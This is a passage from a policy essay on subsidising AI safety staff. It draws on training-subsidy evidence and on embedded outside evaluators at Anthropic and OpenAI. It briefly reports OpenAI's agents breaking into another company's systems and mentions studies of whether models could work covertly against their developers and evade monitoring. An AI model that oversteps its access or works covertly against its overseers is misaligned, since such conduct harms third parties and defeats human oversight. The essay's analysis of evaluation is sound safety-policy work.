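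Hospitals trained about 17% of residents without a direct Medicare payment, probably because residents do a lot of useful work. This doesn't mean that hospitals would train the other 83% without Medicare. Its payments for funded residents may cover teaching staff and equipment that the unfunded ones share, and some hospitals can draw on other public money. GAO counted residents but had no comparison group of hospitals without the subsidy, so the number of places that Medicare creates is unknown.

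The cap's effect on a hospital's incentives is clearer. A hospital with a cap of 100 that trains 120 residents would receive the same direct payment if it trained 119 or 121. Medicare pays for most of its residents but gives it no financial reason to add another or to keep the last one it added. A developer whose safety team exceeded a per-employer subsidy cap would be in the same position.

Congress has since raised the caps slightly. In 2023, officials began to distribute 1,000 new places over five years, and GAO's *Graduate Medical Education* (2025) reports that hospitals received 600 in the first three. According to GAO, almost half of the applicants received places, and these hospitals were similar to the applicants as a whole. The unsuccessful hospitals could therefore serve as a comparison group for measuring what a funded place achieves. An evaluator would have to count all the residents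 at each hospital, though, because a hospital above its cap might use a new funded place for someone it was already paying for.

Another argument is that residents pay for much of their own training. In the theory of training that economist Gary Becker developed in the 1960s, employers have little reason to pay for skills that workers can take to another employer, so workers pay for them by accepting lower wages during training.

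Suppose, using invented numbers, that a resident does work worth $150,000 a year to the hospital and costs $80,000 to teach and supervise. The hospital breaks even if it pays the resident $70,000. That is much less than a fully trained doctor earns, but the resident accepts it because the training leads to a far higher salary later. If Medicare then adds $53,000, the money may raise the resident's pay or stay with the hospital, depending on how hard hospitals have to compete for residents. Either way, a hospital that already trains as many residents as its cap allows has no added reason to train another. GAO's and the Congressional Research Service's figures don't show how the money is divided.

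Trainees in AI safety may also be paying for their training by accepting lower pay. An experienced engineer who takes a large pay cut to join a three-month fellowship gains skills that several employers would value. If the fellowship used a subsidy to raise its stipend, it might not train more people, but it would have a wider choice of candidates because people with a mortgage or children could afford to apply.

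American doctors must complete a residency before they can practise independently, so hospitals can count on a steady supply of applicants at low pay. Safety training is different because nobody has to train at an AI developer before doing safety research, and a trainee with machine learning skills can usually get a well-paid job in capabilities instead.

### Low-skilled workers in England

England's Employer Training Pilots began in six areas in September 2002, and the government added six more pilots in September 2003. They were for employees without a level 2 qualification, the standard that pupils in the UK normally reach at 16. Eurofound's *Government tests new training programme for low-skilled workers* (2003) reports that the pilots gave employees free tuition and paid time off to study, and compensated employers for wages paid during that time. The Institute for Employment Studies'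 *Platform for Progression* adds that the pilots covered basic skills and tested different levels of wage compensation.

These terms were generous because an employer could recover much of the cost of both the course and the lost working time. Eligibility depended on the worker's qualifications, so employers could claim the subsidy even for training they had already planned.

The Institute for Employment Studies assessed the pilots using administrative data, case studies, and surveys of participating employers, learners and training providers. These sources can show how people used the scheme, but not how much training would have happened without it. Abramovsky, Battistin and colleagues (2011) addressed that question in *Providing Employers with Incentives to Train Low-Skilled Workers* using difference-in-differences, comparing the change in training where the pilots operated with the change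 elsewhere.

Suppose the share of eligible workers in training rose from 20% to 26% in the pilot areas and from 20% to 25% in the others. The estimated effect of the pilots would be one percentage point, because the other five would probably have happened anyway. A survey of participants would not show this, because it would cover only people who had received training.

Using data on both workplaces and employees, Abramovsky and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on training during the first three years. They concluded that the pilots involved a high level of deadweight, meaning that much of the subsidised training would have happened anyway. According to a version of the abstract in a co-author's university archive (Battistin 2011), only 10 to 15% of the training under the programme was additional. The effect was not statistically significant, so the true share could also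 be zero.

If 10 to 15% of the subsidised courses would not otherwise have happened, the government paid for seven to ten courses to get one extra. In the earlier example of EU training aid, a government paid a small company €14,000 for ten weeks of an engineer's training. At the same rate, each extra engineer trained would cost the government €93,000 to €140,000.

The pilots led to a national programme called Train to Gain. Abramovsky and colleagues warned that it would not contribute significantly to the government's targets for qualifications unless it achieved much better additionality than the pilots. The programme was also harder to evaluate because it operated everywhere, which left no areas for comparison.

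Level 2 courses for low-skilled workers have little in common with AI safety training, so the figure of 10 to 15% is not a forecast for it. But the reason for the deadweight may carry over, since employers who already train people find it easiest to claim a training subsidy. A developer has to teach every new evaluator to use its internal tools before they can do the job, so a subsidy for this would be almost pure deadweight. Teaching safety methods to a capability engineer is a better candidate for a subsidy, because the company could easily choose not to do it.

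### Student placements in Canada

Canada's Student Work Placement Program pays employers to give college and university students jobs related to their courses. When it began in 2017, it covered half of a student's wages, up to C$5,000 per placement, or 70%, up to C$7,000, for first-year students and under-represented groups. Industry bodies distribute the money. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Evaluation of the Student Work Placement Program* lists a 2018 promise of C$3 million for 500 placements in artificial intelligence, or C$6,000 each, though these were for AI in general, not for safety.

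The cap per post favours employers that pay less. An AI company that paid a doctoral student $40,000 for a term would get back only an eighth of that.

The programme tried to avoid deadweight by requiring placements to be "net new". An employer could claim only for students above the number it had hired in the year before it first received the subsidy. In an example from the University of Waterloo's *Government of Canada's Student Work Placement Program (SWPP)*, a company that hired three students in that year must hire at least four to receive one subsidy.

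The baseline is fixed, so for some employers it is now very old. Under the rules that the Ontario Chamber of Commerce's *Talent Opportunities Program* (2026) applies, an employer that first claimed in 2017 still uses its original baseline. If it has grown a lot since then, it can claim for many students it would have hired anyway.

Employers disliked the rule for more practical reasons. Very large companies struggled to count how many students they had hired the year before. The number of students small companies could take varied from year to year, so a company that took three in its baseline year might not qualify again for some time. Several employers mistakenly thought the rule stopped them from hiring the same student twice.

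The government suspended the rule in 2020 because of the pandemic, and raised the subsidy to 75% of wages, up to $7,500. Employers and the industry bodies asked it to drop the rule permanently, and the evaluation recommended that it consider doing so. Officials agreed to look into this but worried that employers would come to depend on federal money to hire students.

The rule that employers must show a placement is new returned after the pandemic, but in 2026 it was dropped for employers with fewer than 100 staff. The higher rate for under-represented groups has also ended, so the subsidy is now 50% of wages, up to $5,000, for all placements. TECHNATION's *Career Ready Program*, which handles technology placements, confirms both changes.

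Exempting small employers is a reasonable compromise. They made up 82% of the employers in the programme in 2019–20, and some had never taken a student before. At Venture for Canada, one of the industry bodies, about 60% of employers were taking a student for the first time. But a small company that hires a student every summer can now claim for that student too. Researchers could at least use the 100-staff limit, like the ten-employee limit in France's hiring credit, to see whether companies just below it now take on more students than companies just above it.

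No such comparison exists for the programme's early years. The evaluation relied on interviews, case studies, administrative records and surveys. In an exit survey, employers said whether they would have offered a placement without the subsidy:

| Answer | Share of employers | Cost per extra placement if only this group and any above it would have gone ahead anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 20% | $6,250 |
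| Maybe | 41% | $12,800 |
| No | 38% | |

The costs are calculated on the assumption that every placement receives $5,000. Between about 39% and 80% of placements were additional, depending on whether none or all of the "maybes" needed the subsidy.

Even the lower figure is well above the English one, but employers had an interest in saying they needed the money. The answers also came through only six of the industry bodies, and some employers answered more than once because they had hosted several students. In interviews, all 27 employers said the subsidy let them hire more students, but several also said they would have hired at a similar rate without it.

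The evidence on a related programme has the same gap. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Summer Jobs* recommends that the department collect data on whether the programme creates jobs for young people that would not otherwise exist.

The survey was more informative about obstacles other than money. A third of employers said it took too much work to introduce and supervise new students, and nearly as many complained of the administrative burden. A quarter could not find candidates with the skills they needed. Safety teams are short of people who can supervise newcomers, so supervision may be an even more serious obstacle for them.

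The programme has kept growing even though its additionality is still unknown. It supported 1,170 placements in its first year and 8,472 in its third. For 2025–26, Employment and Social Development Canada (2025) had $207.6 million for 40,000 placements, or about $5,200 each. The government has promised $635.2 million over the next three years, with around 55,000 placements in 2026–27 (Government of Canada, *Minister Hajdu highlights Budget 2025 investments to support youth employment*, 2025). If the money is spread evenly, that is about $3,850 per placement. The government appears to have chosen to fund more placements with less support for each. This will suit employers that pay students modest wages, but it will do little for those that pay them at AI researcher rates.

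The programme's payment rules may also favour employers who would have hired anyway. Under the Ontario Chamber of Commerce's rules, an employer must first sign a contract with the student, and the job offer may not depend on the subsidy. This protects students from losing a job if the subsidy application fails. But funding is first come, first served and can run out, so an employer that signs accepts that it may have to pay the full wage. A small safety company that could not take that risk would not apply.

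### Shared safety managers in South Korea

The South Korean scheme pays for safety work itself. Many small workplaces can't afford a safety manager, so the government helps trade associations, cooperatives and industrial park operators hire one to serve their members. These managers visit workplaces with fewer than 50 employees, look for hazards and help remove them. The Ministry of Employment and Labor's press release *소규모 사업장의 산업재해 예방을 위해 공동안전관리자 채용을 지원합니다* (2026) gives the terms for 2026.

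The government pays 80% of the cost of each manager, up to 2.71 million won a month (roughly $2,000), for at most 12 months. The association pays the rest. The cap applies when a manager costs more than about 3.4 million won a month. With 200 managers planned for 2026, the scheme can cost the government at most about 6.5 billion won in a year.

Its eligibility rules are simple enough for an official to check. A manager needs at least two years of practical experience in workplace safety, one year as a safety supervisor, or the qualifications the law requires of a safety manager. The manager may not do any other work for the association, run a business or hold a second job. Associations apply before they recruit, and those in dangerous industries such as construction and manufacturing get priority.

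The rule against other work would be harder to enforce at an AI developer than at a trade association, because the same experiment can serve both safety and commercial purposes.

There seems to be no credible evaluation of the scheme. The ministry reports that 117 associations hired managers in 2025, who visited 4,010 workplaces, about 34 per association. It does not estimate how many managers the associations would have hired without help. Some of the demand for managers probably comes from the Serious Accidents Punishment Act. The Asia Business Daily's *Busan City Launches Customized Industrial Accident Prevention Support with Joint Managers* reports that small businesses were struggling to meet their duties after the Act was extended to them.

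The ministry also quotes an association in the cement industry that had no fatal accidents at its 93 member companies. This is weak evidence, because fatal accidents are rare at small workplaces. If the 93 companies had 30 workers each, and one worker in 10,000 normally died in an accident each year, the chance of a year without a death would be about 76% even if the manager achieved nothing.

From 1995 to 1998, the Korean government paid specialists to visit small workplaces once a month. The Ministry of Labor's *소규모 사업장 안전관리 무료 지원* credits the visits with a 61% fall in accidents, but it gives no figures for similar workplaces without visits. If workplaces tended to join after an unusually bad year, their accidents would probably have fallen the next year anyway.

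The Korean scheme is a poor model for frontier developers, because they can afford their own safety staff and would not let a shared evaluator take knowledge of their models to a rival. It suits small companies better. Ten start-ups that build products on other companies' models might each need an evaluator for five weeks a year, and could share one through an association. The evaluator would also be somewhat more independent than one employed by a single start-up, although the start-ups would still pay part of the salary.

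### When a payment changes an employer's mind

A subsidy creates a training place only if the employer would otherwise lose money on the place, but less than the subsidy is worth. Suppose five employers are each considering one trainee. Two expect to gain from the trainee, and the other three expect to lose $3,000, $10,000 and $40,000.

| Payment per trainee | Trainees | Extra trainees | Total cost | Cost per extra trainee |
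|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | $0 | |
| $5,000 | 3 | 1 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| $15,000 | 4 | 2 | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| $50,000 | 5 | 3 | $250,000 | $83,000 |

A small payment persuades only employers that were almost ready to train someone. A large one persuades every employer, and a smaller share of the places would have existed without it. But each extra place costs the government much more, because it also pays $50,000 to employers that would have trained someone for little or nothing.

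This may explain why England's generous terms produced so little extra training. If most of the employers who signed up already expected to gain from the courses, a higher rate of wage compensation would just have paid them more. Hospitals above their caps likewise expect to gain from training their extra residents. Frontier developers probably expect to gain from training most of their evaluators, since they need them to release models under their own safety policies.

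A small outside evaluator is more likely to lose money on a trainee, because it has fewer senior staff to supervise and the trainee may leave for a developer as soon as the training ends. If a trainee took a day a week from a senior researcher on $500,000, the supervision alone would cost $100,000 a year. Canada's $5,000 would make no difference to whether the evaluator took on a trainee, but a payment for the supervisor's time might. A subsidy for the trainee's wages does nothing for an employer whose main problem is a lack of supervisors. Medicare's support allows for the extra cost of supervision, and EU training aid can cover the cost of trainers.

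The evidence on additionality leaves a very wide range of possible costs. Suppose a government pays $50,000 for each of 100 training places in AI safety, or $5 million in total:

| Additionality | Extra places | Cost per extra place |
|---|---|---|
| 10–15%, as in the English pilots | 10–15 | $333,000–$500,000 |
| 39–80%, from Canadian employers' answers | 39–80 | $62,500–$128,000 |

Much of the difference between the two rows probably comes from how the researchers measured additionality. The English method makes its figure more trustworthy, but the Canadian employers were more like small safety companies because many were new to training and hired students in technical subjects. A government would be wise to budget near the top of the range until it had its own evidence.

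Fixing the number of places controls the budget, but then it matters who gets them. Canada funds whoever applies first, which favours companies that know the forms and have already hired a student. South Korea gives priority to dangerous industries. In the latest American round, there were far more applicants than places. A government with the same problem in AI safety could give priority to employers that had never trained anyone.

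Officials could also choose at random among the small companies and non-profits that met the scheme's standards. If 60 applied for 30 places, officials could count the trainees at all 60 a year later. If the 30 winners had 36 trainees between them and the other 30 had 18, the subsidy would have created about 18 places, or 60% of the 30 it paid for. With groups this small, a few unusual employers could distort the result, but it would still be better evidence than asking the winners whether they had needed the money.

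## Posts paid for by funders outside the company

A charitable foundation, an industry fund or a public institute could fully fund a safety post inside a developer. Frontier developers can afford their own staff, so the case for outside money depends largely on how much control the funder gets over who does the work and what they can publish.

### Three ways to pay for the same post

A funder can give a grant to the company, which then hires someone as it would for any other job. It can award a fellowship to a person, who takes the money to the company for a fixed period. Or it can employ the person itself and lend them to the company, which is a secondment. (In the EU, the exemption from state-aid approval covers secondments only to small and medium-sized companies.)

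| | Grant to the company | Fellowship | Secondment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the person | The company | The funder, if the company agrees | The funder, if the company agrees |
| Who sets the work | The company, within the terms of the grant | The fellow and a supervisor at the company | The funder, within an agreed scope |
| Who controls publication | The company, unless the grant says otherwise | Usually the company | Whoever the contract favours |
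| Who can dismiss the person | The company | The funder can stop the money | The funder |

A contract can change most of these entries. But under all three arrangements the company controls the building and the computers, so it can end the work by cancelling the person's access, even if the funder keeps paying the salary.

A company can use an outside funder's money for posts it would have paid for anyway, as it can with a wage subsidy. This is harder with a secondment, because the secondee is on someone else's payroll and the company's own headcount is easier to compare with its plans. The company could still decide not to hire an evaluator for tests that the secondee already runs.

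### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, an American foundation, recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, which was then a non-profit. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains that the foundation responded by proposing $10 million a year for three years to support OpenAI's work in general. Most of that work was technical research to advance AI.

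Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from what OpenAI bought with the money.

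A board seat gives a funder power that a safety post doesn't, because a company's directors can normally replace its chief executive, while a researcher can only advise. But a researcher can run experiments, which a director who visits once a week doesn't do.

Critics doubted that the money mattered to OpenAI at all. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that OpenAI's real gain was the foundation's endorsement. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. A participant in a later forum discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, gave a friendlier account but also doubted that the money mattered. The participant recalled that Sam Altman of OpenAI would have been happy for Open Philanthropy to join and untroubled if it had declined, and that he was not selling a seat to close a funding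 gap.

If that is right, the $30 million probably added little to the safety work OpenAI would have done anyway. The complaint that the foundation helped to start a dangerous race is also weaker, since OpenAI would have existed without the grant. Any effect on safety would then have come mainly through Karnofsky. One view in the same discussion is that he made room for safety and governance concerns on the board and encouraged other leaders to spend time on them, but that it is hard to establish what a director changed.

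Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether the partnership had changed OpenAI's activities in concrete ways, but its explanation of the grant included no target for safety posts. OpenAI's later safety hiring doesn't show whether the partnership made a difference, because the company grew so much for other reasons.

OpenAI still listed Karnofsky as a director in early 2018, and he left the board in 2021. A grant of the same size would get far less attention now. $10 million is less than 0.2% of OpenAI's stock-based pay alone, which came to about $6 billion in 2025.

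The case also shows that an outside funder can have close ties to a company. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Dario Amodei now runs Anthropic.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Some current schemes are easy to confuse with outside funding for posts at developers. Anthropic itself pays the fellows on its safety fellowship, and its researchers supervise them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, announced the AI Safety Fund in 2023 with more than $10 million from those companies and several charitable donors. The fund's purpose was to support independent researchers, so the companies pay for work done outside them. At $500,000 a post, $10 million would cover 20 people for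 one year.

Embedded evaluators are much closer to a secondment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They would help assess how the company trains its models, among other things. Altman called this a great idea and promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

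Anthropic's outside evaluators had started work by 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff can otherwise talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk.

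METR still employs the six evaluators working at Anthropic. Anthropic requires its evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. So METR presumably pays the six from its own funds, while Anthropic provides the desks and computers. At METR's advertised salaries, they would cost between $1.7 million and $3 million a year. Unless METR replaces them, it also has six fewer people for its other work.

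Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can demand redactions in narrow categories that it set in advance, and METR can publicly object to those redactions without revealing the redacted material. METR has promised that its report will describe the limits on its scope and access, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

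These terms are much better than those of Anthropic's other evaluators. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing only the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in an intermediate tier get more information and can publish without approval. Only METR has reached the top tier. If a donor paid SecureBio's salaries, the non-profit would depend less on Anthropic's money, but Anthropic would still decide whether the public saw the results.

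### Evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI tried a smaller version before Altman made his promise. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the laptops OpenAI lent them never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report on the vulnerabilities the researchers found, and the public got a broad summary. The company could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not disclose the redactions.

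On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In the blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the announcements at length, Zvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that their access is nothing like an employee's.

Apollo will send six people for four months to assess whether OpenAI's models could work covertly against their developers, and whether the company's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning to date. It can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader survey. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and may not tell the public its results for models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study what goes on inside models during training,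 mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

The rules on conversations with staff are especially restrictive. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. OpenAI also approves in advance which employees Apollo can talk to. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if another employee approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. In the same article, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the four can read the company's internal messages.

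OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. This is a reasonable defence of a first attempt, but Altman had promised access like an employee's, and OpenAI already had Anthropic's agreement with METR as a template.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of an assessor's team. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Under such a rule, a foundation could pay an evaluator's full salary without being able to choose the evaluator.

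The evaluators work for their own organisations, but it is less clear who pays for their time. Zvi thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* reports that in mid-November it was uncertain when Apollo's four months would begin, so the signed agreements don't show that all four teams had started.

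### The external auditor in the White House accord

OpenAI links these agreements to a promise it made to the US government, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers of control:

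- technical controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses them
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from both

The accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. A company could therefore satisfy it by choosing and paying its own auditor, the arrangement the Institute for Law & AI warned about at state level. The board committee is more promising because it lets an evaluator report a problem to someone other than the managers responsible for it.

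Six companies have promised to have an internal team that checks their controls. Outside money for these teams would probably pay mostly for staff the companies would have hired anyway, as it would for posts that a law requires.

### Access, future jobs and shares

Unlike an employee, an evaluator paid by a foundation can't lose their salary by annoying the developer. But the evaluator still needs the developer's permission for the next assessment, and according to CNA, experts are concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. An organisation known for embedded evaluations could lose much of its purpose if every developer refused it access.

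There is some evidence so far against the fear that critics lose access. METR helped publish flaws in OpenAI's monitoring on 22 October, and OpenAI signed another agreement with METR less than four weeks later. However, a developer can limit what an evaluator finds without expelling it. The new agreement was narrower than METR wanted, and a second review of the monitoring system still awaited agreement on its scope.

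Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. A bank supervisor works for a public authority with legal powers, and the bank can't pick a more agreeable one, but METR is at Anthropic by invitation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes that legislation include embedded evaluators. That would help most if the law also took the choice of evaluator away from the company. For example, developers could pay a levy to a public body, which would hire and assign the evaluators.

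Outside pay does not protect the employees whom evaluators rely on for information. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. According to Zvi, the stated reason was that they shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. He leaves open whether the dismissals were justified. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

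Future jobs are another problem. An evaluator who hopes to move to a developer for higher pay has a reason to stay on good terms with it. An organisation that a developer might buy can have the same reason. Zvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire is independent, but an evaluator with a possible buyer has far more at stake than its fee.

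Banning evaluators from joining the developer for a year or two after an assessment would reduce this conflict, but it could put off applicants, just as a bar on recruiting from public institutes could. Developers worry that an evaluator could take their secrets to a rival. Anthropic's agreement partly addresses this by keeping the embedded team's work from other METR researchers, even those who collaborate with Anthropic on separate projects.

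### Paying evaluators in cash

An evaluator employed by a developer usually owns shares in the company. If an evaluator holds $3 million in shares and writes a report that delays a release and lowers the share price by 5%, those shares lose $150,000 in value. One proposal is for developers to pay risk assessors entirely in cash.

The proposal covers few enough people that a company like OpenAI could replace their shares with cash, even if it uses shares because it is short of cash. At OpenAI's average of $1.5 million each, replacing the shares of 50 evaluators would cost $75 million a year. A company that investors value so highly could raise this by selling the shares to investors instead.

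A better objection is that somebody has to decide which employees must give up their shares. The decision to release a model may depend on an evaluator's report, a manager's summary of it and the opinion of an engineer on the capabilities team. If only the evaluator gives up shares, the people who can overrule the report still own theirs. Defenders of the proposal answer that companies should define who is responsible for these decisions anyway, which seems right.

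The rule would also make it harder for staff elsewhere in the company to move into evaluation. An engineer who already holds shares would have to sell them or keep a conflict of interest, and private companies often restrict sales. An engineer who expects the shares to double might refuse to move.

Outside funding can achieve the same result as the proposal if the funder pays the whole package and the contract forbids shares. A wage subsidy does not achieve this, because the developer can still pay the evaluator in shares. For example, if a foundation pays a $440,000 salary and the developer adds $1.5 million in shares, 77% of the evaluator's pay comes from the developer and rises in value with the developer's success.

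### A rich company or an independent evaluator

A donor with $3 million a year could pay for six posts at $500,000 each, either at a developer or at an independent evaluator like METR. In the worked example with a fixed baseline, 37.5% of the subsidised posts (120 of 320) would not have existed without the subsidy. If the same share applied to fully funded posts at a developer, the donor would add 2.25 posts. Suppose that five of the six would be new at the evaluator, which has less money of its own. A post at the developer would then have to do about 2.2 times as much good as one at the evaluator to be the better choice.

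Outside funding for a safety post inside an AI developer might be worthwhile. Someone inside the company can change how it trains a model, while an outside evaluator can usually only report what is wrong with the resulting model. A donor can also ask for something the company would not pay for itself, such as a researcher who is free to publish unwelcome results.

A forum post by an employee of Apollo Research, *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, makes a related case for funding companies as well as non-profits. It argues that the type of organisation matters less than the quality of the project, as long as the grant is restricted to that project and the recipient publishes the relevant details. The funder would first pay about $5 million for a year, including $2 million for salaries and overheads. It would pay another $14 million, and later $108 million, only if the project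 met agreed targets.

Staged payment gives the funder more control than Open Philanthropy had over its general grant, because the funder can stop paying after the first year. But readers worried that recipients would learn to score well on the agreed measure without making AI safer. One pointed out that $100 million is a substantial part of all the money available for reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The author replied that funders have enough to pay for such projects without cutting support for existing organisations. If so, a donor can fund both companies and independent evaluators. The author works for an organisation that is building a monitoring product and could apply for these grants.

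For evaluation, an independent organisation seems a better recipient than a developer. It can compare several developers, and its staff don't need a developer's permission to keep their salaries. The main argument for funding the developer used to be that evaluators would gain access, but METR obtained a place inside Anthropic after public pressure and a promise by Anthropic's chief executive, apparently without any donor paying the company. A donor has a better reason to pay a developer directly when an experiment needs the developer's training systems, the developer has already declined to fund the experiment, and the contract protects the right to publish.

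## Whether more safety staff means more safety work

In the worked example, subsidised employers add 67 safety staff, but other employers lose some, so the field gains 33. How much safety work those 33 people do depends on things a wage subsidy doesn't pay for: computing power, access to models, time before a release, and managers who act on what they find.

### What a post needs besides a salary

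Suppose a team of ten has enough chips for 20 experiments a month and uses them all. If the company hires two more people but buys no more chips, the team still runs 20 experiments a month. The experiments may be better planned, but the team's output grows by less than its payroll. Chips can also cost more than people. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip per hour, a researcher who keeps 100 chips busy all year uses $2.19 million of computing, more than four times a $500,000 salary.

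An evaluator needs a version of the model without the filters and refusals that customers encounter, because these can hide abilities that a thief or a determined user could bring out. The evaluator also needs time, because working out why a model behaved oddly can take much longer than running the test. A company in a hurry can easily cut this time. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites reports that OpenAI rushed its safety tests of GPT-4o in 2024 to stay ahead of competitors, and that an internal analysis after the launch found the model had exceeded the company's own standards for harmful persuasion. A bigger team might have completed more tests, but it would have faced the same deadline.

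Five developers answered questions about such conditions for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks. OpenAI gave some outside evaluators a version of its model that had not been trained to refuse, and Google DeepMind switched off the filters relevant to each evaluator's subject. No company reported letting outsiders retrain its model or examine its internal workings. Two companies said the longest continuous access they gave an outside evaluator before release was between two and three weeks.

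The answers also show that safety findings may have little effect on a company's decisions. At OpenAI, outside evaluators finished their tests only after many of the company's own teams had started using the model. The Future of Life Institute urges OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding its Safety Advisory Group, and finds it unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. An extra evaluator at either company would have no more power to delay a release than the current ones.

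A shortage of staff sometimes limits safety work. OpenAI gave METR early access to GPT-5.5, but METR chose not to evaluate the model directly. According to OpenAI, METR was short of capacity and prioritized a broader project with the company. With another evaluator, METR could well have tested the model too.

The index also asked developers how many people worked on technical safety. OpenAI and Anthropic listed their teams without giving numbers. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a figure, which was "10+".

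### OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to find out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. It disbanded the team less than a year later.

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports from about half a dozen anonymous sources that the safety team led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever never received close to the promised 20%. It got a much smaller share through the ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. The team did publish experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn,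 but Leike said publicly when he resigned that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

The promise was also vague. One source said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% for three years and the rest in the fourth. Even if the team had received the full 20%, its share of OpenAI's computing power would have shrunk quickly. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold over 2024 and 2025. If the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 was about what it used at the end of that year, a fifth of it would have been 1.2% of what the company used two years later.

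The team had about 25 members when it closed. At $125,000 each, a wage subsidy would have paid OpenAI about $3.1 million a year for them, whether or not the team received its chips. A government could instead require a company to report the chip-hours that its subsidised staff use each quarter, and reduce the payment if the total falls below an agreed minimum.

The team had also lost Sutskever, who the sources thought was its only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. He had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement. OpenAI moved the remaining researchers into its wider research organisation. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, sees a possible benefit in this, though he also thinks critics have good reason to be sceptical. Safety researchers who sit with the people training the models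 may find it easier to influence the training. But if they have no budget of their own, they compete with product work for compute.

### Where the saved money goes

If pay rises 11%, a volume subsidy gives employers $176 million. Their wage bill for safety staff rises by $104 million, because they employ 67 more people and pay everyone more. They can spend the other $72 million on anything, including capability research. Rules about who counts as safety staff can't prevent this, because employers do employ the people they claim for, but spend less of their own money on them.

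For frontier developers, $72 million is not very much. At $2.50 per chip per hour, it would pay for about 3,300 chips for a year, while Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone was using the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. The diversion therefore seems to be more a waste of public money than a danger, even in the models where cheaper inputs make a race less safe. With a fixed baseline, employers would have nothing to divert, because the raises alone cost them more than they receive.

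Safety research can also directly make products more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. OpenAI listed it in 2023 as a current technique for aligning AI systems, and it also made chatbots much more useful to customers.

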